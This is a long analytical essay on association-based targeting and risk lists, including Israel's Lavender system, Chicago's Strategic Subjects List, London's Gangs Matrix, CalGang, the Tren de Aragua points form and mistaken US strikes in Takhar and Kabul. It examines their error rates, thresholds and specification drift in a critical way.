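The officers did not list the features Lavender used. The examples in +972 Magazine's report are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. All three come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender. Sariel described a "target machine", without naming Lavender, and wrote that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds others on its own. Part of such a machine's specification could therefore change without anyone deciding to change it.

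Human Rights Watch also used the book in its 2024 analysis of four Israeli military tools, along with a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that relied on positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology.

+972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by the same unit's AI chief, "Col. Yoav". He described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." According to him, the military first used the system in May 2021, to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. But according to the magazine, the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the war that began in 2023. Lavender may therefore be a later version of the system he described,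 or a separate system.

If Lavender does use positive-unlabelled learning, its list of known members was probably unrepresentative of the membership. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The known militants were therefore likely to be more senior, or to have attracted attention in some other way, while most of the people Lavender had to find were junior. This would violate Elkan and Noto's assumption that every member has the same chance of being on the list.

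Human Rights Watch argues that applying the technique to a large population involves a great deal of "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too strong as a general criticism, because the technique can work well with representative examples, but it is reasonable where the examples are so unlike the people sought.

Later commentary has repeated the inference with fewer caveats. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's method. He and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock had published a paper on the system in June 2026. Rehak cites journalists' investigations for the kinds of data Lavender uses, so the interview is not independent confirmation.

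The clues suggest that Lavender may have combined suspicion by contact, such as sharing a chat group, with suspicion by resemblance, such as changing phones. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to known operatives. Two brothers who phone the same family members will have similar calling patterns even if a program ignores their calls to each other. The reported mistakes therefore do not show whether Lavender passes scores along links as a relational classifier does.

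### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on military operatives, and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack.

In a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database". According to the statement, an analyst cannot identify someone as a target solely because that person appears in it. The analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. The IDF updated the statement on October 19, 2026, without specifying what it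 had changed. The phrase "general-purpose database" appears to predate the update, because the legal journal *JUSTICE* had already quoted it.

The denial sent to the Guardian is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. The two would be consistent if the IDF had stopped using that tool or does not consider such a ranking a prediction.

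The IDF's longer statement makes a narrower claim, that Lavender does not select targets autonomously and cannot be the sole basis for choosing them. A program that rated everyone in Gaza and left approval to officers could fit that description. The statement does not mention a score, a threshold, a 90 percent accuracy test or a 20-second review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF also does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

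The accounts differ partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The procedures may have existed while commanders allowed officers to skip them. Listening for a man's voice would not meet the IDF's own requirement to examine the intelligence independently. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could show which account is more accurate, but the IDF's statements don't include these figures.

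### Signs of drift

The officers described changes that correspond to each of the four kinds of specification drift. The first was to the definition of a "human target". They said that before the war the term meant a senior military operative whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were nearby, and that after October 7 the army extended it to every operative in Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. The army made this change as a policy decision, so it was not drift in the sense used here. The IDF maintains that international law already treated any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, and that its legal policy therefore did not change during the war.

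The meaning of "operative" also seems to have changed less formally. B. said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, the program began to suggest police officers and civil defence workers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Another officer wondered whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary or someone who had left the organisation.

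The IDF's published definition covers members of organised armed groups and people who take a direct part in hostilities. A rescue worker with no military role would not meet it. If B.'s account is accurate, this is specification drift, because the standard applied in practice changed while the official definition stayed the same. The officers' accounts do not establish who changed the standard or whether anyone recorded the change.

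The seeds may have had the same problem. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. He argued that this was a mistake even for someone who thought these people deserved to die, because it taught the program to look for a civilian pattern of communication. A rescue worker might regularly phone hospitals, drivers and local officials, as do many people with no connection to Hamas.

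There is less evidence that a proxy feature stopped working. One officer said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war, because they lose them or give them to friends and family. If Lavender counted phone changes as suspicious, as Sariel proposed for such a machine in his book, the war would have made that feature much less informative. But no officer said that Lavender used this feature, or described how its operators allowed for the displacement of most of Gaza's population.

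The evidence about phones as selectors is more direct. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home. The voice check would not have caught these errors, because the new user was also male. According to Human Rights Watch, Gaza's telecommunications ministry counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two residents. Some people without a subscription were young children, but many adults must at times have shared or borrowed a phone.

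B. also said that the threshold moved. On days without enough highly rated targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and commanders shouted at officers to bring them more. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives separate evidence of pressure for targets, citing an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By November 10, the army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets. These totals make B.'s description of the pressure more plausible, but they do not show that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold.

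In another case, the list grew without any change to the scores. An officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes. He acted, in his words, "totally of my own accord" and later came to see this as a serious decision. By his account, a relatively junior officer did not have to ask anyone senior before changing whom the army was preparing to attack. The IDF would reply that a commander still had to approve each strike.

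### What the 90 percent figure measured

According to the officers, the army approved the wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 reached this conclusion after adjusting the algorithm and its search parameters, so the unit that built the system also appears to have evaluated it.

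The sample contained only people Lavender had selected, so the result is an estimate of precision. If the sample had 300 people, the margin of sampling error would be about 3 percentage points. Larger uncertainties are what the checkers counted as correct and whether the result still applied after the threshold moved.

+972 Magazine reports that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing, which implies a narrower standard. If, for example, the checkers judged 270 of 300 people to be affiliated, but 50 of the 270 were police officers or civil defence workers, the result would be 90 percent under the broad definition and 73 percent for fighters alone. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in the magazine, describes the 10 percent error rate as one measured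 by the system's "own lax criteria".

The size of the list is another reason to doubt that 90 percent of the people on it belonged to Hamas's military wing. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, but the Guardian cites pre-war US and Israeli estimates that the wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. The figures could still be consistent if many of the people marked belonged to PIJ or if the estimates were too low.

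The checkers may also have sampled a shorter list, drawn up with a higher threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lavender first marked 10,000 people, 90 percent of them militants, and a lower threshold then added 27,000 people, 60 percent of them militants. Precision for the whole list would be 68 percent, even though the original test was accurate. Each threshold therefore needs its own test. The officers said internal checks had found 90 percent accuracy, but did not say whether anyone repeated the checks after the definition or the threshold changed.

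Even if the 90 percent figure held for the full list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been marked by mistake. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.16 percent among Gaza residents who were not militants, close to the 0.18 percent in the NSA's first random forest test. Precision could be far higher than in the courier search because militants made up 1 to 2 percent of Gaza's population, while al-Qaeda's couriers were a tiny share of Pakistan's.

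Officers relied on the list's overall accuracy when they approved individual names. One told the magazine that even if you aren't sure about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". But errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. A list could be 90 percent right overall and still be wrong about most of the people on it who had recently received a second-hand phone. The original check may also have missed these errors if it established that a phone had belonged to a militant but not who was using it now.

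The figure does not cover members whom Lavender missed, because none of them could be in the sample. Operators could have raised precision by listing only the most obvious militants.

In *NAZA*, an officer gives a higher error rate of about 15 percent, according to ICS Film's *Venice 2026 review* (2026). For 37,000 people, that would mean 5,550 mistakes. The review does not explain whether the figure came from a later test, a different threshold or the officer's own impression, so it is weak evidence that accuracy had fallen.

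### The database of named fighters

A different Israeli database partly shows how the military classified the dead. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified military intelligence list. The list named 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and PIJ. As of May 2025, it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead.

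Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. The 8,900 named fighters made up about 17 percent of that total, and the headline figure of 83 percent is the remainder. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the list left out members whom the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's total may also have been too low.

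The military confirmed that the database existed. Its first reply to +972 Magazine and Local Call did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, without saying why. A spokesperson did not immediately explain why the response had changed.

The investigation gives some evidence of how loosely soldiers could classify people after killing them. In August 2024, when its count still relied largely on commanders' reports, the army claimed to have killed 17,000 militants. The later database required a piece of intelligence about each person it recorded as certainly dead, and its total nine months afterwards was about half as high. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". +972 Magazine also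 cites a Haaretz investigation which found that only 10 of 200 people the military had reported killing as terrorists could be verified as Hamas operatives. Judging a targeting system by such reports would greatly overstate its precision.

The figures do not measure how often Lavender was wrong. They cover deaths from every kind of attack, without distinguishing intended targets from bystanders. If every strike killed one correctly identified fighter and five civilians, 83 percent of the dead would be civilians even though the system had made no mistakes. Two of the officers in the 2024 report said that the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a high civilian share is compatible with either accurate or poor classification. The IDF denies that it sets such limits by category.

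There is also no evidence that this database is Lavender, although the IDF describes Lavender as a database too. The sources said that military intelligence had compiled the list of names from Hamas and PIJ documents captured by the army, which the journalists could not verify. If that is correct, the list could provide a fairly independent test of Lavender. Someone with access to both lists could count how many of the people Lavender marked appeared in the groups' own records, and how many recorded members it missed. If 33,300 of Lavender's 37,000 names matched, for instance, Lavender would have missed about 14,000 people on the other list, or 30 percent. The comparison would have to exclude anyone who joined after Lavender's list was drawn up, and anyone added to the database because of Lavender. The journalists obtained only the totals, not the names needed for this test.

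## Gang and violence-risk lists with published audits

Outsiders have had better access to several police lists that select people partly by association than to SKYNET or Lavender. Researchers followed the people on Chicago's list for a year, and California's state auditor checked entries in a gang database against their supporting records. A regulator investigated London's list, and the form that the US government used in 2025 to identify members of a Venezuelan gang became public through a lawsuit. Error rates from these lists do not carry over to military targeting, but the cases show in detail how selection by association can go wrong.

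### Chicago's list and its co-arrest links

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation in *Predictions put into practice*. The model used only two inputs: the number of people arrested alongside the subject who later became homicide victims, and the number of homicide victims two links away, through a shared co-arrestee. Both covered five years and gave more weight to recent links.

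The seeds were murder victims, so a link to one suggested that a person was in danger, not that they were a threat to others. The department still treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest".

Each district was supposed to list its 20 highest-scoring residents and anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public, so a fairly low score could be enough in a quiet district. Headquarters staff also changed the list using their own intelligence, so some high-scoring people were left off.

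### What the RAND study found

The police would not assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to resemble the people on the list in age, sex, race, arrest history and risk score. The weighted group was as informative as about 273 closely matched people. They compared the two groups' outcomes over one year.

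People on the list were no more or less likely than the matched group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. Given the study's standard error, the plausible range is about 1.2 to 6.7 times.

Officers contacted people on the list more often, but the extra contact did not explain the arrests. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects, although it was a list of potential victims. That may explain the arrests, or headquarters staff may have listed people they already suspected, using intelligence that the researchers could not match on.

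The list had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate. Homicides were already falling when it was introduced. There were about four fewer per month afterward, but the researchers found a larger drop when they reran the analysis as if the list had begun in any of the previous six months. Most commanders had received little guidance on what to do about the people listed, beyond contacting them.

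The arrest result also affects how to judge later versions of the list. According to Saunders and colleagues, the model's builders reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure counts arrests, some of the apparent accuracy could come from police looking for suspects on the list, a form of the selective verification described earlier. Counts of homicide victims avoid this problem because deaths are recorded whether or not the victim was on a list.

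### Networks and the risk of being shot

The police took the idea from research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who found that people with social ties to homicide victims were more likely to become victims themselves. Upturn, a research group, notes that he did not help create the list. The RAND data support his finding, because the model used links formed before March 2013 and the researchers counted later deaths.

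| Group | People | Homicide victims in the following year | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| At least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrest record but no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Under 0.01% |

Among people with an arrest record, those with a link were killed at about 12 times the rate of those without one. About 3 percent of people with a link were shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with 0.2 percent of arrestees without one. These figures do not adjust for age or arrest history. People with a link had been arrested 11 times on average, and someone with many arrests has more chances to be arrested alongside a future victim. The links probably did help predict risk, but the raw ratio may overstate how much.

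That information was still of limited use for choosing individuals. More than 99 percent of the people on the list were not killed that year, and the list included only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims. Even a list of everyone with a link would have missed 338 of the victims, or 83 percent. Three deaths are also too few to tell whether the people on the list were at greater risk than others with links.

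### How Chicago's list changed

By the fifth version, the model no longer used co-arrest links. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the model's inputs as age at latest arrest, gang affiliation, recent trend in criminal activity, and counts of several kinds of arrest and victimisation. Version 1 estimated the risk of being murdered, while the later model estimated the risk of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting.

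There were good reasons to revise such a crude first model, and some of the changes may have improved it. But the specification drifted through versions 2 to 5, and neither the police nor RAND evaluated any of them. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and still listed co-arrests as an input.

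By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The model scored everyone the police had arrested in a four-year period, including people arrested for minor offences, so this was not a flagged group like the original 426. Gunshot victims with no arrest record received no score.

Some officers treated having a score as evidence of gang ties. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, only 16.3 percent were confirmed gang members. Several senior officers thought the scores were only for a programme that warned people at risk and offered them social services, but written orders also allowed the scores to be used to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

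The Inspector General's office reviewed the last two versions, using police data, arrest reports, training material and interviews. It found that scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so people could keep a high score after years without an arrest, and new arrests did not count. It also found that an arrest raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. The department ended the programme on November 1, 2019.

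The faults in Chicago's list were therefore mostly in the definition, the threshold and the record-keeping. The co-arrest links were the best-supported part of the original design, and the department had dropped them by version 5.

### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming victims of it, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. In 2018 it held about 3,500 people, some as young as 12, each rated green, amber or red for their risk of violence, The Independent reported.

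The official criteria described two different groups. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* quotes a rule that more than one reliable source must identify a person as a gang member. The model's stated focus also included people "at risk through being associated with a gang". A boy threatened by a gang could fit the second description without meeting the first.

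The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix after a complaint from Amnesty International. It accepted that the database had a valid purpose but found that the police were using it unlawfully, partly because it did not properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders (ICO, *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix*). In its enforcement notice, quoted in OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures*, the ICO also criticised the police for failing to separate high-risk from low-risk people, which could lead to disproportionate action against someone with a low rating.

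In November 2018 the ICO ordered the police to explain more clearly what makes someone a gang member and what evidence is needed. It also told them to erase informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria, because those lists meant that someone removed from the Matrix could remain under suspicion. The order also addressed a threshold that made too little difference in practice.

The police later removed 374 people, roughly a tenth of the number reported in 2018. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with gangs matrix enforcement notice* reports that the regulator was then satisfied. The removals did not come from a random sample, and some people may have met the criteria when police first added them, so the figure is not an error rate. The force maintained that the Matrix had saved lives and prevented serious violence. It retired the Matrix in 2024.

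### California's CalGang

CalGang is a database that police forces across California use to share information on suspected gang members. It held records on more than 150,000 people in November 2015, according to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016). An officer normally needed two of ten criteria to list someone as a member. The criteria included having "been seen associating with documented gang members" and spending time in gang areas. Someone who lived in a gang area could meet both by chatting with a listed neighbour on their street.

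Once a person was listed on the database as a member, officers counted them as a full gang member when assessing their contacts, as with the hard labels in Galstyan and Cohen's experiments. Each time officers recorded a new criterion, the five-year period before the record was due for deletion also restarted, so occasional sightings with the same neighbour could keep someone listed indefinitely.

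The auditor chose 100 people, 25 from each of four police agencies, and looked for documents to support the 563 criteria entered for them. The auditor found too little support for 131 of the criteria, or 23 percent. The remaining evidence did not justify including 13 of the 100 people.

| Criterion | Share of people initially entered using it | Unsupported entries in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
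| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Seen in gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Arrested for an offence typical of gangs | 11% | 29 of 70 |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% | 8 of 11 |

In the 28 unsupported association entries, the files did not show that the person's companions were gang members, and some did not mention a companion. One man's only supported criterion was association, because an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had just left. The database also recorded him as having admitted membership, although he had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and had asked not to be housed with its members.

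Some explanations were circular. When the auditor questioned whether possessing ammunition was a gang offence, a Sonoma County official replied that it was "a gang crime" when a gang member did it. A Los Angeles official said that the "reliable source" who had identified one person as a gang member was the officer making the decision.

The seeds had weak records too. The agencies could show for only one of nine gangs that it had met the definition when they added it, although the auditor found that the others did meet it by the time of the review. The database also lacked basic data checks. It listed 42 people as under the age of one, including 28 recorded as having "admitted" gang membership, and more than 250 people had deletion dates over a century away.

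The figure of 13 in 100 does not apply to the whole state because the auditor did not draw a representative sample. It also measures missing evidence, not mistaken membership. The auditor accepted an officer's written judgement that a tattoo or style of dress was gang-related, so an officer's mistake would have passed if it was well documented. Some of the 13 may have been gang members whose files lacked evidence. Three of the four agencies accepted the auditor's recommendations. Sonoma County rejected the findings and said it met or exceeded the legal guidelines.

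A list based on association does not have to keep growing. In 2014, agencies added 17,607 people to CalGang and removed 34,937, nearly all by automatic deletion. The expiry rule worked for most records but failed for some.

### The 2025 guide to Tren de Aragua members

In March 2025 the US government invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans it identified as members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes a points form for deciding who was a member. The form became public when a lawyer for the deportees filed it in court with Sarabia Roman's *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025). It lists 20 kinds of evidence, including these:

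| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | 10 |
| Messages to or from known members | 6 |
| Tattoos showing membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Clothing, logos or drawings showing allegiance | 4 |
| Living with known members | 2 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Often seen closely associating with known leaders and members | 2 |

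A person with 8 points or more counted as a member. Officers could also classify someone with 6 or 7 points as a member after consulting a supervisor and government lawyers. At least one category had to involve conduct or information from the previous five years.

As a safeguard, the form requires the officer to consult a supervisor and lawyers if all of someone's points come from symbols and association, even if the total is 8 or more. But messages fall under a different heading, "Documents and Communications", which covers "communicating with" known members as well as discussing business with them. A man who shares a flat with a member and texts him about the rent could therefore score 2 points for living with him and 6 for the messages. He would reach 8 points without any crime or gang symbol, and the extra consultation would not apply, though a supervisor would still have to approve the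 decision.

The man's contact with his flatmate counts twice, since people who live together usually text each other. The seeds are also uncertain, because neither the memo nor the form defines a "known member". Officers could apparently treat someone as a known member because that person had already scored 8 points, which would let suspicion pass from one flatmate to the next. A low score did not clear anyone, since a total of 5 points or fewer "is not a finding" that the person is not a member, according to a footnote.

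The form's weaknesses are in its seeds, links and threshold. The memo gives no evidence that the points distinguish members from other people, and it allows no hearing or appeal to challenge the points.

The evidence about individual deportees is weaker than the evidence about the form. Several families told the Miami Herald, in a report republished by ArcaMax, that officials had identified their relatives as gang members solely because of tattoos. Caracas Chronicles' *How Air Jordan Can Land You In a Salvadoran Prison* (2025) describes Andry, an asylum seeker whom an immigration official judged to be a member because of a crown tattooed on each wrist, above the words "mom" and "dad". Tattoos alone are worth 4 points, so if officials had no other evidence, they either ignored the form's threshold or counted the tattoos under more than one heading. These accounts come from families and the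 press and cannot show how often such mistakes happened.

The administration said it had verified that all the deported Venezuelans had connections to the gang, according to a CBS News report quoted in Reason's *Deported for Innocent Tattoos?*. Even if that is true, the memo requires membership, which is narrower than having connections.

In February 2026, a federal judge ordered the government to arrange the return of some of the men it had sent to a prison in El Salvador. The government appealed, and the judges seemed divided at a hearing on September 25 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported*). As of September 30, courts were still deciding whether officials should face consequences for the original flights (Ansari and Meraji, 2026, *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?*).

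In August another appeals court dismissed a separate challenge because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs, ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reported. The court did not rule on the use of the law. None of these decisions settled whether the points system identifies members correctly.

### What each kind of access revealed

| What outsiders could examine | Errors they found | What remained unknown |
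|---|---|---|
| Chicago: later deaths and arrests of people on and off the list | The list missed almost all victims and may have led to more arrests | Whether the people arrested for shootings were guilty |
| Chicago: scores, training material and staff | Old scores, undocumented changes and false beliefs about what a score meant | How accurate versions 2 to 5 were |
| London: a regulator's investigation of the database and its use | Confusion of victims with offenders, and poor control of low-risk records | What share of people did not belong on the list |
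| California: the documents behind individual entries | Contacts, admissions and arrests without evidence | Whether people with well-supported entries were really gang members |
| Tren de Aragua: the blank form and its instructions | Ordinary contact can be enough to reach the threshold | How officers applied the form to most people |

The RAND researchers could not have found the man in the garage because their data recorded what happened to people but not why the police had listed them. Finding that a list led to more arrests required following similar people who were not on it, which California's auditor did not do. Someone who read only the rules would have found neither problem.

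No one in these cases measured a gang list's precision, which would require establishing membership without relying on police judgement. Chicago's first model was easier to test because murders are recorded independently of the list. A check like California's should be possible for the Tren de Aragua guide, since the memo requires the Department of Homeland Security to keep every completed form and its supporting documents.

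## Strikes based on contacts and association

The intelligence behind a military strike usually stays secret, so investigators can't request it the way California's auditor could request the file behind a database entry. They have to start with who was killed and work backwards. In two strikes in Afghanistan, investigators learned enough to show how a phone call or a visit to a house led US forces to the wrong man. No public evidence indicates that a relational classifier chose either target. Analysts appear to have drawn the links themselves, but a program working on a contact graph could make the same inferences.

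### Takhar: two men and one phone

On September 2, 2010, US aircraft attacked a car in a convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. In *The Takhar attack*, Clark (2011) concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was helping his nephew run for parliament. Clark interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials, and senior officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack, so part of her account of the intelligence comes from the unit itself.

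Long extracts from her report in Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) show how the unit reached its target:

1. A detainee in US custody gave information that led the unit to one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin.
2. The unit monitored mobile phones and mapped a cluster of people connected to the Taliban and the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied armed group.
3. Amin had been calling numbers in Kabul. Analysts came to believe that the SIM card for one of those numbers had passed to Amin himself.
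4. The person using that SIM called himself Zabet Amanullah, which the analysts took to be Amin's alias.
5. The unit tracked this person and attacked the car he was in.

Amanullah was using his own name. In contact-graph terms, the analysts had merged two nodes into one. Suppose Amanullah's phone made 100 calls in a month, four of them to Amin and the rest to people nobody suspected. With Amin as a seed, guilt by association under the relational neighbour formula would give Amanullah a score of 0.04. If analysts instead decide that the phone is Amin's, its score becomes 1, and they also attribute Amin's rank and record of attacks to the person using it.

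A merger also changes how other people look. Amanullah's relatives and fellow campaigners had been two hops from Amin, through Amanullah. After the merger they were one hop from Amin, and a candidate's many calls and meetings could look like a commander's network.

More surveillance of the phone could not correct this mistake by itself, because it would show where Amanullah went and whom he met, but not whether he was Amin. When Clark pressed the officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they were "not tracking a name, but targeting the telephones". They had not looked into his biography.

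Other observations could have shown that Amanullah and Amin were two different men. Amin later said that they had spoken to each other by phone about two days before the strike, which would have been impossible if they were the same person. The unit may not have been monitoring the number Amin used, so the call does not prove that analysts ignored a warning. Amanullah's passport stamps were another possible check. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, they put him in India for medical treatment when analysts thought their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

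In Takhar, the analysts apparently believed that a phone had changed hands when it had not. Officers who used Lavender described the opposite mistake, in which a phone passed from a militant to someone else and the army missed it.

### The dispute over who died

The US military did not accept that it had made a mistake. Ten days after the strike, ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) called the attack "selective, surgical and legitimate", though the assessment team could not rule out civilian casualties. The team saw no campaign material on the outside of the car in the aircraft's video. Its leader said the remaining question was why an election official or candidate was travelling "with a known terrorist". He treated the campaign as suspect because he took the identification as settled, even though finding the man with a campaign was a reason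 to doubt it.

General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition, was just as certain. "We didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew," he said in *Kill/Capture*, a documentary for the US television series Frontline (Grey and Edge, 2011). He cited days of continuous aerial surveillance confirmed by other intelligence. US officials told the filmmakers that Amanullah had led a double life and that insurgents had said after the strike that the target was dead.

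Some local testimony fitted the US account. A district chief quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review described Amanullah as a former jihadist commander who had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan, and ISAF had said that its target came from Pakistan that spring. But these details would also match if the unit had been tracking Amanullah all along. In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), a NATO spokesman said that the coalition had followed the target for nearly six months. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent but still had contact with some Taliban fighters, which would explain the calls even if he was not leading a double life.

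The best evidence of a mistake is that Amin was still alive. Michael Semple, a Harvard researcher and former UN official, interviewed him in Pakistan months after the strike. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark's organisation, as saying that she checked the man's identity by comparing what he said about himself with the biographical details the Special Forces had given her and with two independent sources. NATO's spokesman called this impossible, because intelligence had confirmed Amin's death. The insurgents' reported remarks are weaker evidence than the interview, since the insurgents could have been repeating the coalition's own announcement. Amin said he had learned from the media that the attack was meant for him, and had told nobody.

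The military said it had proof but could not release it without exposing its methods. Such proof might show that Amanullah helped the Taliban, but it would be hard to reconcile with Amin's survival.

Nine other people died in the strike. ISAF's first statement, reproduced in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), said that eight to 12 "insurgents" were killed or injured and that several passengers carried weapons. Clark found that all nine were civilians working on the campaign. She asked US military lawyers whether being close to a listed target was enough for a civilian to be assumed a combatant. If it was, one wrong identification could change the status of everyone in the car.

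### Kabul: a visit to a house

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla outside a family home. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Drone operators had watched him for about eight hours.

The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews. US officials told the newspaper that the surveillance began when his car left a compound they believed to be an Islamic State safe house. Ahmadi had made several stops that morning to pick up colleagues and a laptop, and the newspaper could not tell which stop the officials meant. One was the home of the aid group's country director, close to where militants fired rockets at the airport the next day from a similar car, so the military may have had roughly the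 right area and type of vehicle.

| What Ahmadi did | What made it look suspicious |
|---|---|
| Stopped at houses on his way to work | Officials believed one of them was a safe house |
| Collected a laptop bag | It came from a stop on a suspected bomber's route |
| Drove a white Toyota Corolla | The military expected an attack with such a car |
| Loaded containers of water to take home | From the air, they could have been explosives |

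A shared place is a link in a contact graph, so the suspected house was in effect a seed and Ahmadi was one hop away. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the official inquiry, had no reason to question the original intelligence. According to Janes, he told reporters that the correlation of that intelligence "to a specific house" and to the car probably broke down. The error therefore resembles the one in Takhar, except that it involved a building instead of a phone.

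The visit also distorted how observers interpreted everything else Ahmadi did. Suppose it gave him a 5 percent chance of being a bomber, and observers then saw five ordinary acts that they judged twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds double five times, from 1:19 to 32:19, and the chance rises to 63 percent. If an aid worker would do those five things just as often as a bomber, the chance should have stayed at 5 percent, and eight hours of watching would have made observers more confident without giving them any more evidence.

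Said's inquiry blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, found no violation of the laws of war and did not recommend criminal discipline. The Intercept (2021) noted that Corollas are common on Afghan roads and criticised the inquiry for accepting so little evidence as justification for the strike. The inquiry called the decision understandable given the perceived threat to US forces at the airport. That defence is relevant to whether the officers acted reasonably, but it does not make a bag or a common car better evidence.

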